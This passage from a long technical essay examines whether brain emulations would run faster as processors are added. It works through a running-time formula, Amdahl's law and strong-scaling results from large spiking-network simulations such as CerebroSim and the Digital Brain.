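|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁹ | 0.989 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.0 × 10⁹ | 0.495 | 1.98 | 2 |
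| 3 | 8.1 × 10⁹ | 0.124 | 7.4 | 8 |
| 6 | 6.5 × 10¹⁰ | 0.0155 | 38 | 64 |
| 8 | 2.6 × 10¹¹ | 0.0039 | 67 | 256 |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10¹² | 0.0010 | 84 | 1,024 |

The first doubling of processors increases speed to within 1% of a perfect doubling, and an owner who saw only the first three doublings would probably conclude that speed rises in proportion to the number of processors. Between the sixth and seventh doublings, at about 9 × 10¹⁰ processors, the time spent on parallel work falls below the serial time, which more processors can't reduce. At that point the emulation runs at half its maximum speed. The tenth doubling adds another 500 billion processors and makes the emulation 8% faster.

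If Yudkowsky's chips gained only more processors over the next six doublings, these emulations would think 38 times faster, not 64 times as he expects. The six doublings after that would speed them up by a further factor of about 2.3, while he would expect another factor of 64.

### What moves the ceiling

Since the ceiling doesn't depend on P, only changes to d, s, h, L or δ can raise it. The next table shows the example with one or two quantities changed at a time.

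| Change | Chain term | Latency term | Highest speed factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010 | 0.001 | 91 |
| L falls to 0.1 microseconds | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 99 |
| L rises to 10 microseconds | 0.010 | 0.010 | 50 |
| δ falls to 0.1 milliseconds | 0.010 | 0.010 | 50 |
| s doubles | 0.005 | 0.001 | 167 |
| d falls to 100 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 500 |
| d falls to 100 and L to 0.1 microseconds | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 909 |

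In this example, better networks alone would achieve almost nothing, because the chain term is ten times the latency term. Increasing the processors' serial speed, s, would help a good deal, but serial speed has risen only slowly since the mid-2000s. Halving the time step, h, would double the chain term and lower the ceiling to 48. The most promising quantity to improve is therefore d, which depends on how finely a program can divide the work of a single neuron.

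The example has 10¹⁴ operations per step. Feng and colleagues put the largest mammalian brains at about 10¹¹ neurons, which would leave 1,000 operations per neuron per step. Setting d to 1,000 thus amounts to giving each neuron to one processor, which works through the neuron's operations in order. If all neurons were alike and nobody could split their work, 10¹¹ processors would reach the ceiling of 91 and any further processors would be idle. (The formula gives 48 for the same machine, because of the double counting.)

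But much of a neuron's work is adding up inputs, and addition is easy to divide among processors. Five hundred processors can add 1,000 numbers in pairs, 250 of them can then add the 500 results in pairs, and so on until one total is left after ten rounds. This would reduce d from about 1,000 to ten, plus a few operations for the voltage. However, the processors have to pass partial sums to one another between rounds. One processor does all 1,000 additions in a microsecond, while the ten rounds would take 10 microseconds over a network with a latency of 1 microsecond. Splitting a neuron makes the emulation faster only if the processors can pass a number along in less than about a tenth of a microsecond, so they would have to be very close together, probably on the same chip.

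Schöfmann and colleagues do something like this on the cortical benchmark. Their fastest version spreads each neuron's incoming synapses over sixteen cores. Each core keeps its own copy of the input buffer, and the cores add the copies together in every cycle. Spreading the synapses over more cores left each core fewer spikes to look up, but it also created more copies to combine and made the load less even, so an intermediate number of cores was best.

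In neurons with realistic branches, the voltages along a branch depend on one another, which makes one neuron's work harder to split across processors. Cremonesi and Schürmann leave such splitting out of their model and cite earlier work in which speeding up individual neurons became difficult beyond a limited number of cores. So d can probably fall below a neuron's whole workload, but I would not count on the hundredfold reduction that pairwise addition suggests.

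L isn't constant either, because an exchange usually takes longer with more machines. *Communication Sparsity in Distributed Spiking Neural Network Simulations to Improve Scalability* (Fernandez-Musoles, Coca and Richmond, 2019) divides communication time into waiting for the slowest process, agreeing to exchange data, and transferring it. Cremonesi and Schürmann assume a common method in which the machines form a ring and pass data from neighbour to neighbour until every machine has all of it. This takes P − 1 rounds of about 1.8 microseconds each, including the processors' own overhead, so an exchange takes 56 microseconds among 32 machines and 1.8 milliseconds among 1,000. With δ at 1 millisecond, the latency term for 1,000 machines would be 1.8, and the emulation could not run in real time however fast its processors were. Their formula for communication agreed well with measurements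 on 4 and 32 machines, but it may not hold for thousands.

Better methods need far fewer rounds. If the number of machines that have the data doubles in each round, a billion processors need about 30 rounds, and every doubling of P adds one more. At 1 microsecond per round, the illustrative emulation's speed factor would peak at just under 20, with about 7 × 10¹¹ processors. Adding more would slow it down, because the extra rounds would take more time than the extra processors saved.

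Cremonesi and Schürmann predict the same general pattern. For a network of fixed size, speed rises with the number of machines up to a threshold, after which more machines help less and can even slow the network down. At large cluster sizes, latency always becomes the main bottleneck. The neurons' level of detail matters less as machines are added. On ten machines, a large network of neurons with a single voltage each runs roughly 10,000 times faster than one whose neurons have realistic branches, but on the largest clusters the advantage shrinks to about a hundredfold. This is because greater detail mostly increases W, and the work term is the part of the formula that more machines reduce.

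### Conditions for a gain in speed

If the work term makes up a share f of the running time, doubling the processors multiplies the speed by 1/(1 − f/2). This is 1.98 when f is 99%, 1.33 when f is 50%, and 1.05 when f is 10%. Yudkowsky's equation holds only while f is close to 1, which means W/(P·s) must be much larger than the serial floor. Every doubling of P brings the two closer together.

Even where the work term dominates, doubling the number of processors halves it only if memory can supply data fast enough. Cores on the same chip share a connection to main memory, and in simulations of this kind a few cores can use all of it. Cremonesi and Schürmann measured one routine, which computes the currents through synapses, on an 18-core processor. One core took 24.6 clock cycles per synapse update, and all 18 together took 4.4, which is a speedup of 5.6 times rather than 18. Delivering spikes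 also wastes memory bandwidth, because the processor fetches 64 bytes to use 8 of them. They estimate that the memory bandwidth of one such chip can support about 10,000 neurons of the simplest kind in real time. By that estimate, 10¹¹ neurons would need the bandwidth of ten million chips, and twice that to run at double speed. Once the existing memory connections are full, new processors therefore help only if they come with their own, as they do in whole new machines and in chips like Graphcore's, where every core has its own memory.

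The load also has to be even, because at each exchange all processors wait for the busiest one. Balancing the load is harder when each processor has less work. In Schöfmann and colleagues' simulation, each thread handles an average of only 2.7 active synapses per step. With so few, chance alone makes the load uneven. They calculate that the busiest of about 35,000 threads would have 4.4 times the average load even if the program didn't group synapses. Grouping raises the ratio to between 5 and 14. If doubling the number of processors raised the busiest processor's load from 4 to 5 times the average, the work term would fall by 37.5% instead of 50%.

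Finally, the software has to be able to use the new processors. SpiNNaker, a machine made of many simple, low-power cores, at first ran the cortical benchmark twenty times slower than real time. It reached real time only after programmers redistributed the synapse processing to suit that model. More hardware can even slow a simulation down, as it did when Schöfmann and colleagues doubled the number of chips.

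### The dispute over a million cubes

Karnofsky (2021) argued in *The Duplicator* that copying people could lead to explosive productivity. A commenter replied that emulations might make large numbers of copies unnecessary, because one person running 1,000 times faster could solve a hard problem more efficiently than 1,000 people who would each have to understand it first. The commenter expected no serious serial bottleneck, and suggested dividing the brain into a million small cubes, each simulated by a machine that communicates only with the machines for the six adjacent cubes. The commenter estimated that the emulation might then run 500,000 times faster than on one machine. The speedup might even exceed a million, because a machine with less to simulate can keep more of it in fast memory.

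A second reader objected that communication between neurons is a serial bottleneck. With more processors, each one spends more of its time waiting for input from the others. At about one processor per neuron, the processors spend nearly all their time waiting, and additional hardware is useful only for running more emulations.

Both readers could be right, since they had different numbers of processors in mind. In the illustrative emulation, a million processors are 999,989 times as fast as one, so the first reader's figure of 500,000 is, if anything, low. Even with that speedup, the speed factor would be only 0.001. With one processor per neuron, or 10¹¹, the speed factor is 48 by the formula, and adding more processors would gain little, as the second reader said. The processors then spend only about 5% of their time waiting for messages. For them to wait 90% of the time, an exchange would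 have to take about 180 microseconds instead of 1, which is what a ring of 100 machines needs.

They therefore disagree about whether L/δ stays small as P grows. The first reader's best argument was that brain signals travel at only tens of metres per second and have to cross the space in between, so each machine needs only the signals that enter through the six faces of its cube.

Taken literally, this scheme makes latency a tighter limit on speed as machines are added. A human brain has a volume of a little over a litre, so dividing it into a million cubes gives each one sides of about 1 millimetre. A signal travelling at 10 metres per second crosses a cube in 0.1 milliseconds. If every signal passes from cube to cube, δ is at most that long, and with L at 1 microsecond the latency term is 0.01. With a billion cubes, the sides are a tenth as long, the latency term is 0.1, and the speed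 factor can't exceed 10. To prevent this, latency between adjacent processors would have to shrink along with the cubes. Latency within a single chip is much lower than a microsecond, but the processors for a billion cubes would not fit on one chip.

Slow signals are more useful if the program sends each spike directly to its destination as soon as the neuron fires. A signal that travels 10 centimetres at 10 metres per second takes 10 milliseconds of brain time, so the computers have that long to deliver the message. Longer connections allow more time for delivery, so the emulation's maximum speed depends on the shortest connections between neurons on different machines.

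A third reader thought bandwidth would be the limit. In this reader's invented example, each machine can supply 10 units of computing and 10 units of data per second, and a real-time emulation needs 10 units of computing and 1 of data. Two machines can double the speed, but each needs all the data in half the time, so the total traffic is 4 units. Three machines need 9 units, and adding more brings no further gain. That limit applies only if all the traffic shares a single 10-unit connection. If each machine has its own, the emulation can run at up to 10 times real time. When the first reader brought up the slowness of nerve signals, the third agreed that traffic would grow less steeply than in the example. It would still grow faster than the computing, because smaller cubes have more surface relative to their volume.

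Cremonesi and Schürmann's predictions support the second reader's concern more than the third's. Network bandwidth was not the main bottleneck in any of their configurations, but latency always became one on large clusters. But their clusters had at most 10,000 parallel processes, a hundredth of the number of cubes.

The first two readers also disagreed about P. The first said that data centres had around 100,000 processors, while a brain has 100 billion neurons, so there seemed to be a long period ahead in which adding processors would increase speed. The second replied that one system of chips already had about 100 million circuits built to act as neurons, so a computer able to run a whole brain might be highly parallel from the start. The first reader hadn't known that such parallel systems already existed, and was no longer sure.

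## What happens when real brain simulations are given more processors?

Several teams have timed brain simulations on machines of different sizes. Simulations with billions of neurons speed up almost in proportion to the hardware, but those with published speeds run dozens of times slower than a brain. The fastest small simulations run about twenty times faster than living tissue, and at that speed adding processors can slow them down.

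The usual measure is *strong-scaling efficiency*, which is the gain in speed divided by the increase in processors. If four times as many processors make a simulation three times faster, the efficiency is 75%. Yudkowsky's equation holds only if the efficiency is close to 100% at every doubling.

### A human-sized network on 11 million cores

In September 2026 a team at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou described *CerebroSim*, a simulation with 86 billion neurons (about as many as a human brain has) and 100 trillion synapses. It ran on 18,432 nodes, or separate computers, of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Each node has 608 cores, for a total of 11.2 million. The simulated neurons are of the simplest kind, with a single voltage each.

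The full network needs at least 4,608 nodes to fit in memory. Each node has 576 gigabytes, so this minimum provides about 2.7 petabytes, or 27 bytes per synapse. LineShine has 22,680 nodes, just under five times the minimum, so the team could test the full network only over a narrow range of node counts. They also simulated half and a quarter of a brain, which fit on fewer nodes.

| Network | Nodes | Increase in nodes | Efficiency | Gain in speed |
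|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 4,608 to 18,432 | 4 times | 94% | 3.8 times |
| Half | 2,304 to 9,216 | 4 times | 93% | 3.7 times |
| Half | 2,304 to 18,432 | 8 times | 71% | 5.7 times |
| Quarter | 576 to 9,216 | 16 times | 90% | 14.4 times |

For the half-brain network, the first two doublings of the number of processors together made the simulation 3.7 times faster, but the third made it only a further 1.5 times faster. The team attributed the smaller gain to the nodes no longer having enough computing to do while messages were in transit.

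The whole-brain network may also be close to the point where its efficiency falls. On 18,432 nodes it has 4.7 million neurons per node, the same as the half-brain network had on 9,216 nodes, just before its efficiency fell. Another doubling would take 36,864 nodes, more than LineShine has.

The quarter-brain network on 9,216 nodes has the same number of neurons per node as the half-brain network on 18,432, but its efficiency was still 90%. So having less work per node doesn't fully explain the drop. Exchanging spikes probably also takes longer on a larger machine, as it does in the running-time formula when latency grows with the number of processors.

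### How CerebroSim hides its messages

Each node runs sixteen processes, which are separate copies of the program with their own neurons. On average, a process sends spikes to about 19,000 other processes, in messages averaging 357 bytes. Network links come close to their full bandwidth only with packets of several kilobytes. With 357-byte packets, they would use about 4% of that bandwidth.

CerebroSim therefore arranges the processes in a virtual grid and passes messages from process to process along fixed routes, instead of sending each message straight to its destination. Messages with the same next stop travel in one packet. The process at that stop unpacks the packet, keeps the messages meant for it and regroups the rest for the following stop.

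A message that makes several stops takes longer to arrive, but most spikes aren't needed immediately. The average delay in the model is 76 time steps. At each step, the program sends the urgent spikes first, then uses the remaining capacity for spikes needed later. If too many packets are already in transit, it holds back the less urgent ones so that they don't delay the rest. This approach made the whole simulation between 59% and 262% faster than a standard method in which every process receives all the spikes and discards those it doesn't need.

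Some spikes in the model have a delay of only one step, so the program can't postpone sending them. These spikes account for the small amount of communication that the program couldn't overlap with computation. When the same network runs on more nodes, each node finishes its computation sooner, which leaves less time for communication to overlap with it.

These results don't give CerebroSim's speed factor. When the team enlarged the network in step with the machine, which grew from 144 nodes to 18,432, computing time stayed between 2,867 and 2,930 seconds. But the team doesn't state in the text how many seconds of brain time those runs simulated. A simulation can have an efficiency of 94% at any speed factor, because efficiency only compares its performance on different numbers of nodes.

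The network also isn't a copy of anyone's brain. The team used brain scans to set the number of neurons in each small region and the probability of connections between regions, then drew the individual synapses at random. The synapses never change, so the network can't learn. Because they are random, the program doesn't have to store them and can draw a neuron's synapses again from the same random seed whenever that neuron fires. In a test on 144 nodes, this and a more compact index reduced memory use to 22% of what a conventional layout needed. An emulation would have to store its synapses because they must match a particular person's, so it would need a larger machine.

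### Two large simulations with known speeds

A team led from Fudan University in Shanghai had already simulated 86 billion neurons, with 47.8 trillion synapses, on 14,012 graphics chips (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022, *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*). Their model, the Digital Brain, took 65 seconds to simulate one second of brain time when its neurons fired about 7 times a second, 78.8 seconds at 15 times and 118.8 seconds at 30 times. It therefore ran at about 0.015, 0.013 and 0.008 times real-time speed.

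The highest rate produces more than four times as many spikes as the lowest, but the simulation takes only 1.8 times as long. Much of the time must therefore go into work that the chips do whether or not neurons fire.

The Digital Brain uses time steps of 1 millisecond, ten times longer than those in the cortical benchmark. At a speed factor of 0.015, each step takes 65 milliseconds of calendar time. That is about 70 million clock cycles for a chip running at 1.1 gigahertz, compared with 8,000 per step for Schöfmann and colleagues' simulation. The latency of a single message, a microsecond or two, hardly matters when steps take this long. Lu and colleagues instead mention memory and network bandwidth, which more hardware can increase. The load was also uneven, because some brain regions have far more neurons and connections than others. The researchers roughly halved the traffic at the busiest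 chip by choosing carefully which neurons to put on which chip.

Each graphics chip's memory determines how many neurons it can hold, so the full model probably couldn't run on many fewer chips. These speeds all come from the same 14,012 chips, so they don't show how another doubling of the number of chips would affect speed.

The Digital Brain is closer to a particular person's brain than CerebroSim is, because the team built it from scans of one of the authors. The team then adjusted the model until its simulated scanner signals resembled his. At rest, the two sets of signals had an average correlation of 0.93. In a second experiment, he rated how pleasant he found a series of pictures, and the ratings the team predicted from the model's activity correlated with his at 0.575.

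But the match is at the scale of the scanner, and the smallest volume the scanner can distinguish in the cortex contains about 830,000 of the model's neurons on average. Inside each volume, the program draws connections and their strengths from statistical distributions. The cortical neurons have about 1,000 synapses each, although Lu and colleagues say the real number can be as high as 10,000. The model also leaves out learning and the delays between neurons. Without delays, every spike has to arrive before the next step, so the model couldn't use CerebroSim's method of hiding communication.

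The third large simulation has fewer neurons but models each in far more detail. A Japanese and American team simulated the entire cortex of a mouse on Fugaku, a supercomputer in Japan. According to the University of Electro-Communications (2025), whose researchers led the Japanese side, the model has 86 brain regions, 26 billion synapses and neurons with 15 types of ion channel. The title of the team's paper gives the number of neurons as 9 million. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who led the American side, told GeekWire (2025) that each neuron consists of hundreds of connected compartments, each with its own voltage. One second of brain time took at most 32 seconds to simulate, a speed factor of at least 0.031. Arkhipov said simulations this detailed are often thousands of times slower than real time, even when much smaller.

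*CerebroSim* gives the machine's size as 145,728 nodes and reports strong scaling to more than 150,000. Fugaku has 48 cores per node, so this was about 7 million cores for 9 million neurons, or 1.3 neurons per core. To use many more cores, the program would have to split individual neurons among them. Neulite, the simulation software, already uses some parallelism inside each core through instructions that process several numbers at once.

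Arkhipov thinks that a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit in Fugaku's memory, but simulating one second of its activity would take about six hours if running time grew in proportion to the number of neurons. He also stressed that a model isn't complete or accurate just because a supercomputer can run it. The mouse model lacks plasticity (the changes in connections that come with learning) and the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole regions, and its sensory input is crude.

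The next table compares these simulations with the fastest run of the cortical benchmark from Schöfmann and colleagues.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neurons per processor | Speed factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CerebroSim | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 7,700 per core | not stated |
| Digital Brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 6.1 million per graphics chip | 0.008 to 0.015 |
| Mouse cortex | 9 million | 26 billion | 1.3 per core | at least 0.031 |
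| Cortical benchmark | 77,169 | 300 million | 13 per core | 22.7 |

The number of neurons per processor roughly indicates how many more processors a simulation could use. CerebroSim's cores have thousands of neurons each, so the team could spread the work over many more cores before having to split a neuron. The benchmark and the mouse cortex simulation have few neurons left to spread. They ran at very different speeds when they reached that point, because a neuron with hundreds of compartments takes much longer to compute than one with a single voltage.

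### Small networks

The cortical benchmark, also called the Potjans-Diesmann microcircuit, is small enough to run on many kinds of machine. The best speed factor on it rose about 37-fold between 2018 and 2023, from 0.54 on a graphics chip to 20 on neuroAIx, the cluster of 35 reconfigurable chips. On average, it more than doubled each year. An ordinary server with two of AMD's 64-core processors runs the benchmark at a speed factor of about 1.5.

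Schöfmann and colleagues' 2026 figure is only 13% higher than neuroAIx's. Both simulations take between 4 and 5 microseconds per step, and Schöfmann and colleagues' simulation slowed down when they doubled the number of chips, as we would expect if speeds were saturating. But a single comparison can't establish that progress has stopped, especially since the two machines have little in common and few teams compete for the record.

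The earlier gains also came only partly from more processors. Better software brought SpiNNaker up to real time, and neuroAIx uses chips and a network configured for this kind of simulation. Both approaches reduced the minimum run time set by serial steps instead of adding processors.

SpiNNaker was designed to run brain models in real time, not faster. Steve Furber, who led the project, told Scientific American that the way ordinary supercomputers connect their processors is much less suited to this. He believed that SpiNNaker could simulate larger networks in real time than any other machine. It had 500,000 processors when it simulated the microcircuit's roughly 80,000 neurons. On a machine designed this way, adding processors allows a larger brain to be simulated, which is weak scaling. Cremonesi and Schürmann note that the memory bandwidth of each SpiNNaker node limits how many numbers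 per synapse it can read in a time step. This makes the simulated brain less realistic by ruling out some of the more complicated synapse models.

Analogue chips reach the highest speed factors. Each neuron on the chip is an electronic circuit whose voltage follows the same equation as a biological neuron's, so the chip doesn't have to compute the voltage step by step. The circuit's voltage changes much faster than the biological neuron's because its capacitors are small and charge quickly. Cremonesi and Schürmann cite a speed factor of about 1,000 for one such chip, Spikey. BrainScaleS-2, a later system from the same laboratory in Heidelberg, also runs about 1,000 times faster than biology.

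The chain term in the running-time formula disappears because nothing has to finish one step before starting the next, but the latency term remains. At a speed factor of 1,000, a delay of 0.1 milliseconds in the brain lasts 100 nanoseconds on the chip, and a spike sent to a neuron on another chip has to arrive within that time. The networks of the supercomputers described above would be too slow.

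An analogue chip can also hold only a small network. A BrainScaleS-2 chip has 512 neuron circuits and about 131,000 synapse circuits, and a neuron circuit can't simulate several neurons in turn, as a processor core can. The microcircuit's 300 million synapses would fill more than 2,000 of these chips.

An analogue machine wouldn't speed up as Yudkowsky's equation requires, either. Its designers fix its speed when they choose the circuit's components. Doubling the number of chips lets it simulate twice as many neurons, but a thought takes as long as before. These chips are good evidence that artificial neurons can run 1,000 times faster than biological ones, but not that more parallel capacity makes a brain faster.

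### Simple and detailed neurons reach different limits

Cremonesi and Schürmann's performance model helps explain why the mouse cortex and the microcircuit stop gaining speed for different reasons. It covers three models of brain tissue. In the simplest, Brunel, each neuron is represented by a single voltage, and an incoming spike adds a fixed amount of current. In Simplified, each neuron also has a single voltage, but a spike opens channels in the membrane, and the resulting current depends on the voltage at that moment. Reconstructed uses the same kind of synapse as Simplified, but its neurons have realistic branches.

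Simulating one neuron for one millisecond of brain time requires moving 8 kilobytes of data to or from memory in the Brunel model, 130 kilobytes in the Simplified model and 59 megabytes in the Reconstructed model. If the program reuses data while they are in the processor's cache, an 18-core processor should be able to run about 39,000 Brunel neurons in real time, 790 Simplified ones or 3.9 Reconstructed ones.

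Dividing by 18 gives a rough speed for one neuron per core:

| Model | Neurons in real time on 18 cores | Speed factor with one neuron per core |
|---|---|---|
| Brunel | 39,000 | 2,200 |
| Simplified | 790 | 44 |
| Reconstructed | 3.9 | 0.2 |

These speeds leave out communication between machines. A network of Brunel neurons with one neuron per core would spend almost all its time exchanging spikes, because each step needs so little computing, so latency would limit its speed. A network of Reconstructed neurons wouldn't reach real time even if messages arrived instantly. Keeping all the data in the fastest cache would raise its speed factor only to about 0.5, and one such neuron doesn't fit there. It could run faster only if the program divided each neuron among several cores, or if the cores themselves became faster. The mouse cortex simulation uses different neurons and processors but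 is in a similar position, with almost one core per neuron and a speed factor of 0.03.

Cremonesi and Schürmann also calculated what would happen if one part of the hardware became ten times better. On a large cluster, cutting network latency tenfold would make both of the simpler models considerably faster, whatever the size of the network. For the Reconstructed model, no single improvement helps much on most machines, because another part of the hardware then limits the speed. On the very largest clusters, latency becomes the main limit for this model too, and cutting it tenfold gives nearly ten times the speed.

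The shortest delay between neurons has a similar effect. In the calculations, the two simpler models spent most of their time on communication when this delay was short, and most of it on computing when the delay was longer. The Reconstructed model spent most of its time on computing at every delay tested.

The firing rate also affects speed, but only above a certain threshold. Above it, the Brunel model slows down almost in proportion to the number of spikes, while the Reconstructed model's threshold is so high that realistic rates typically have no effect. As neurons fire more often, the main limit shifts from latency towards memory bandwidth. An active brain might therefore run more slowly than a resting one but gain more from additional machines.

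CerebroSim partially tests the prediction that latency limits every large cluster. Cremonesi and Schürmann considered up to 10,000 processes and networks of up to 100 million neurons. CerebroSim used almost 295,000 processes, and communication still added little to its running time. This doesn't contradict their model, because CerebroSim's network was 860 times larger than their largest, which gave each process plenty to compute, and because they assumed that machines stop computing while they exchange spikes. But it shows that simulating a large network, and communicating while computing, can let a simulation use many more processes before latency limits it, though the half-brain result suggests that the limit still exists.

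### Végh's performance wall

János Végh, a computer scientist, expected brain simulations to stop scaling much earlier. In *The performance wall of parallelized sequential computing* (2019), he starts from Amdahl's law and counts everything that processors can't do in parallel as serial, including waiting, communication and the work of the operating system. He adds that this serial share can depend on the number of processors, so a gain measured on a small machine may not hold on a larger one.

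Végh thinks that brain simulation does especially badly because of its time steps. Simulators commonly synchronise all their processors once per millisecond of brain time. *The need for modern computing paradigm* (2019) treats this interval as another clock cycle, a million times longer than the processor's own cycle of about a nanosecond. The processors also all send their messages at the end of the interval, which causes a burst of traffic. According to *Do we know the operating principles of our computers better than those* (2020), large neuromorphic systems such as SpiNNaker have the same limitation because they synchronise in the same way. A later paper by Végh, *Which scaling rule applies to large Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), puts the possible gain for brain simulation at about 1,000.

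The comparison of the two clocks is misleading. The millisecond is simulated brain time, so processors don't have to wait for a real millisecond to pass. They can start the next interval as soon as the last message arrives, which is how Schöfmann and colleagues' simulation can run faster than real time. *Finally, how many efficiencies supercomputers have?* (2020) acknowledges that biological time and computing time aren't directly related. Synchronisation slows the simulation because processors have to wait for the slowest one and for messages to arrive.

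The burst of messages is a problem for a simple program, but CerebroSim largely avoids it by sending spikes before their targets need them.

Végh's numerical estimate also has a weak basis. *Finally, how many efficiencies supercomputers have?* calls its efficiency figure for brain simulation a "reasoned guess". The figure assumes that the researchers behind an earlier simulation stopped adding cores when more would have increased power use but not performance.

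The later results are hard to reconcile with a maximum gain of 1,000. The smallest machine on which CerebroSim simulated the whole brain already had 2.8 million cores. If the maximum gain were 1,000, using four times as many cores would have made almost no difference, but it made the simulation 3.8 times faster.

Végh is right that these machines run far below their theoretical performance. CerebroSim sustained 24.44 quadrillion operations per second on 18,432 nodes, about 1.1% of their theoretical maximum. On 144 nodes, with a correspondingly smaller network, it achieved 1.2%. Using 128 times as many nodes therefore can't have caused more than a small part of the loss. Most of it probably comes from cores waiting for data from memory inside each node.

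The networks in that last comparison grew along with the machine, which is weak scaling, and Végh rejects weak scaling as a guide. He says Gustafson made an arithmetic error by leaving out the time that the other processors spend idle while one does the serial part. But Gustafson was comparing the parallel machine with a single processor doing the same work, and a single processor wouldn't have to repeat the others' idle time, so Gustafson's formula is correct for what it measures. Végh's better point is that the formula leaves out communication, which might have slowed large simulations as they grew.

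When the simulated network grows in proportion to the number of processors, simulations have so far slowed down only slightly. CerebroSim's weak-scaling efficiency was 91% over the 128-fold increase, or 77% including startup and shutdown. RIKEN, the Japanese research institute that operates Fugaku, reports that the MONET simulator's running time also stayed nearly constant as the number of nodes grew by orders of magnitude. The largest MONET network had 45 billion neurons and 35 trillion synapses. These results suggest that larger brains could be simulated with little slowdown, but they don't show that a given brain would run faster.

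### From four times the hardware to a thousand times

Végh put the limit too low, but his warning about extrapolation still applies to CerebroSim. Amdahl's law gives an idea of what an efficiency of 94% over a fourfold increase implies. If s is the share of the running time on 4,608 nodes that additional nodes can't reduce, then

1/(s + (1 − s)/4) = 3.76

and s is about 2.1%. The simulation could therefore never run more than about 47 times faster than it does on 4,608 nodes. With a thousand times as many nodes, it would run 45 times faster, at an efficiency of 4.5%.

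Even this may be too optimistic, because it assumes that the serial time stays the same as the machine grows. The half-brain network was 93% efficient over a fourfold increase in nodes, which implies a serial share of about 2.5%. With that share, Amdahl's law predicts 85% efficiency over an eightfold increase, but the team measured 71%. The time that more nodes couldn't reduce had roughly doubled between 9,216 and 18,432 nodes.

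CerebroSim's way of sending messages lowered it, and better software could lower it again, so 47 is not a firm limit. But Yudkowsky's example of engineers who receive chips from six doublings ahead requires a 64-fold gain in speed. The whole-brain measurements cover two doublings, and the longest series, for a quarter of a brain, covers four.

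## Would the first emulations leave room for more parallelism?

Yudkowsky's argument works only if the first emulations run on machines that don't yet exploit all of a brain's parallelism. A rough test is how many neurons each processor would handle at the start. If each handled a thousand, we could double the number of processors about ten times before having to split a neuron between two of them. Most of the possible gain would already have happened if each processor handled only one neuron. The number depends on how much biological detail an emulation needs, and on whether computing power was the last obstacle to building one.

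### How much computing a human brain needs

The usual starting point is the roadmap Sandberg and Bostrom wrote after a 2007 workshop in Oxford. Its estimates for a human brain run from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second, and from about 0.6 petabytes of storage to more than 10²⁷ bytes. The range in computing power spans fifty doublings. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the requirement remains this uncertain because nobody knows how much detail a faithful emulation needs.

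They use two reference cases. In the simple one, each neuron has a single voltage. In the detailed one, each neuron has five compartments with their own ion channels, and its synapses briefly weaken or strengthen with use. Neither case includes long-term learning, so neither emulation could form new memories.

For a mouse, the estimate in the simple case is about 0.3 million operations per second and 15 kilobytes per neuron. If human neurons need the same, 86 billion of them would take 2.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and 1.3 petabytes. For the detailed human case, the 2026 essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and 3 to 5 petabytes. Its author used a language model for many of the estimates.

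Colossus, a cluster that xAI built from 100,000 Nvidia H100 graphics chips, is a convenient machine for converting these totals into neurons per processor. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory and can do 67 trillion ordinary operations per second, using 16,896 arithmetic units that each work on one number at a time. The table shows how many H100s a real-time emulation would need.

| | Simple neurons | Detailed neurons |
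|---|---|---|
| Chips needed for the operations | 390 | 209,000 |
| Chips needed for the memory | 16,000 | 37,500 to 62,500 |
| Neurons per chip | 5.3 million | 410,000 |
| Neurons per arithmetic unit | 320 | 24 |

In the simple case, memory determines the number of chips. Storing 1.3 petabytes at 80 gigabytes per chip takes about 16,000 chips, so each chip would simulate about 5.3 million of the brain's 86 billion neurons. In the detailed case, the number of operations determines it, and matching the speed of a living brain would take about twice as many chips as Colossus has. On Colossus, the emulation would run at slightly under half that speed, with 860,000 neurons per chip.

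The detailed figure assumes that the program updates every synapse at every time step. If it updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, the essay's estimate falls to between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations per second, and memory becomes the limit again. The essay's hardware estimate for this version is 10,000 to 40,000 H100s. But storing 3 to 5 petabytes would take at least 37,500 H100s, so estimates below that presumably rely on compressing the data.

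On these numbers, an owner could double the number of arithmetic units four to eight times before reaching one neuron per unit. The actual limit could be higher or lower. About 98% of the operations in the detailed case take place at synapses, and each neuron has around 2,000 synapses, so a program might also divide single neurons among several units. But messages between chips may stop the gains sooner. The cortical benchmark stopped speeding up at about 19,000 neurons per chip, still about eight doublings away from the simple case.

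The table also assumes that the chips run at full speed, but brain simulations run far below it. CerebroSim achieved about 1% of its machine's theoretical maximum. At 1%, a detailed emulation that updated every synapse at every step would need 21 million H100s to run in real time. Each chip would then simulate about 4,100 neurons, with about four arithmetic units per neuron. Updating every synapse at every step is regular work that would probably use the chips more efficiently than CerebroSim did, but the count of 24 neurons per unit is clearly a best case.

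### Memory brings processors with it

Memory requirements affect the count less obviously, because computers have gained processing power much faster than memory. Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's Earth Simulator, which in 2004 could perform 4.1 × 10¹³ operations per second and had 10 terabytes of memory, with the American supercomputer El Capitan, which can perform 1.74 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and has 5,400 terabytes. Processing power grew about 42,400-fold, but memory grew only 540-fold.

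The Earth Simulator had enough memory for 670 million simple neurons at 15 kilobytes each. Running them in real time would have taken 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, five times what the machine could do. El Capitan has enough memory for 360 billion such neurons, and its theoretical maximum speed is sixteen times what they need to run in real time. Anyone who buys enough memory for a brain today therefore also gets a lot of parallel capacity, including some that Yudkowsky expected to come from later generations of chips.

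If this trend continues, emulations that arrive later will start with fewer neurons per processor, even if their owners buy the smallest machine that can hold them.

More biological detail works against this by giving each processor more to do, but it doesn't always leave more room for speed. For example, simulating individual atoms requires time steps of about a femtosecond, so one second of brain activity would take 10¹⁵ steps. Even if a two-gigahertz processor finished a step every clock cycle, that would take almost six days, and adding processors wouldn't shorten it. Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect anyone to emulate a brain this way, but they think atomic simulations will help set the parameters of simpler neuron models.

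### If computing power is the last obstacle

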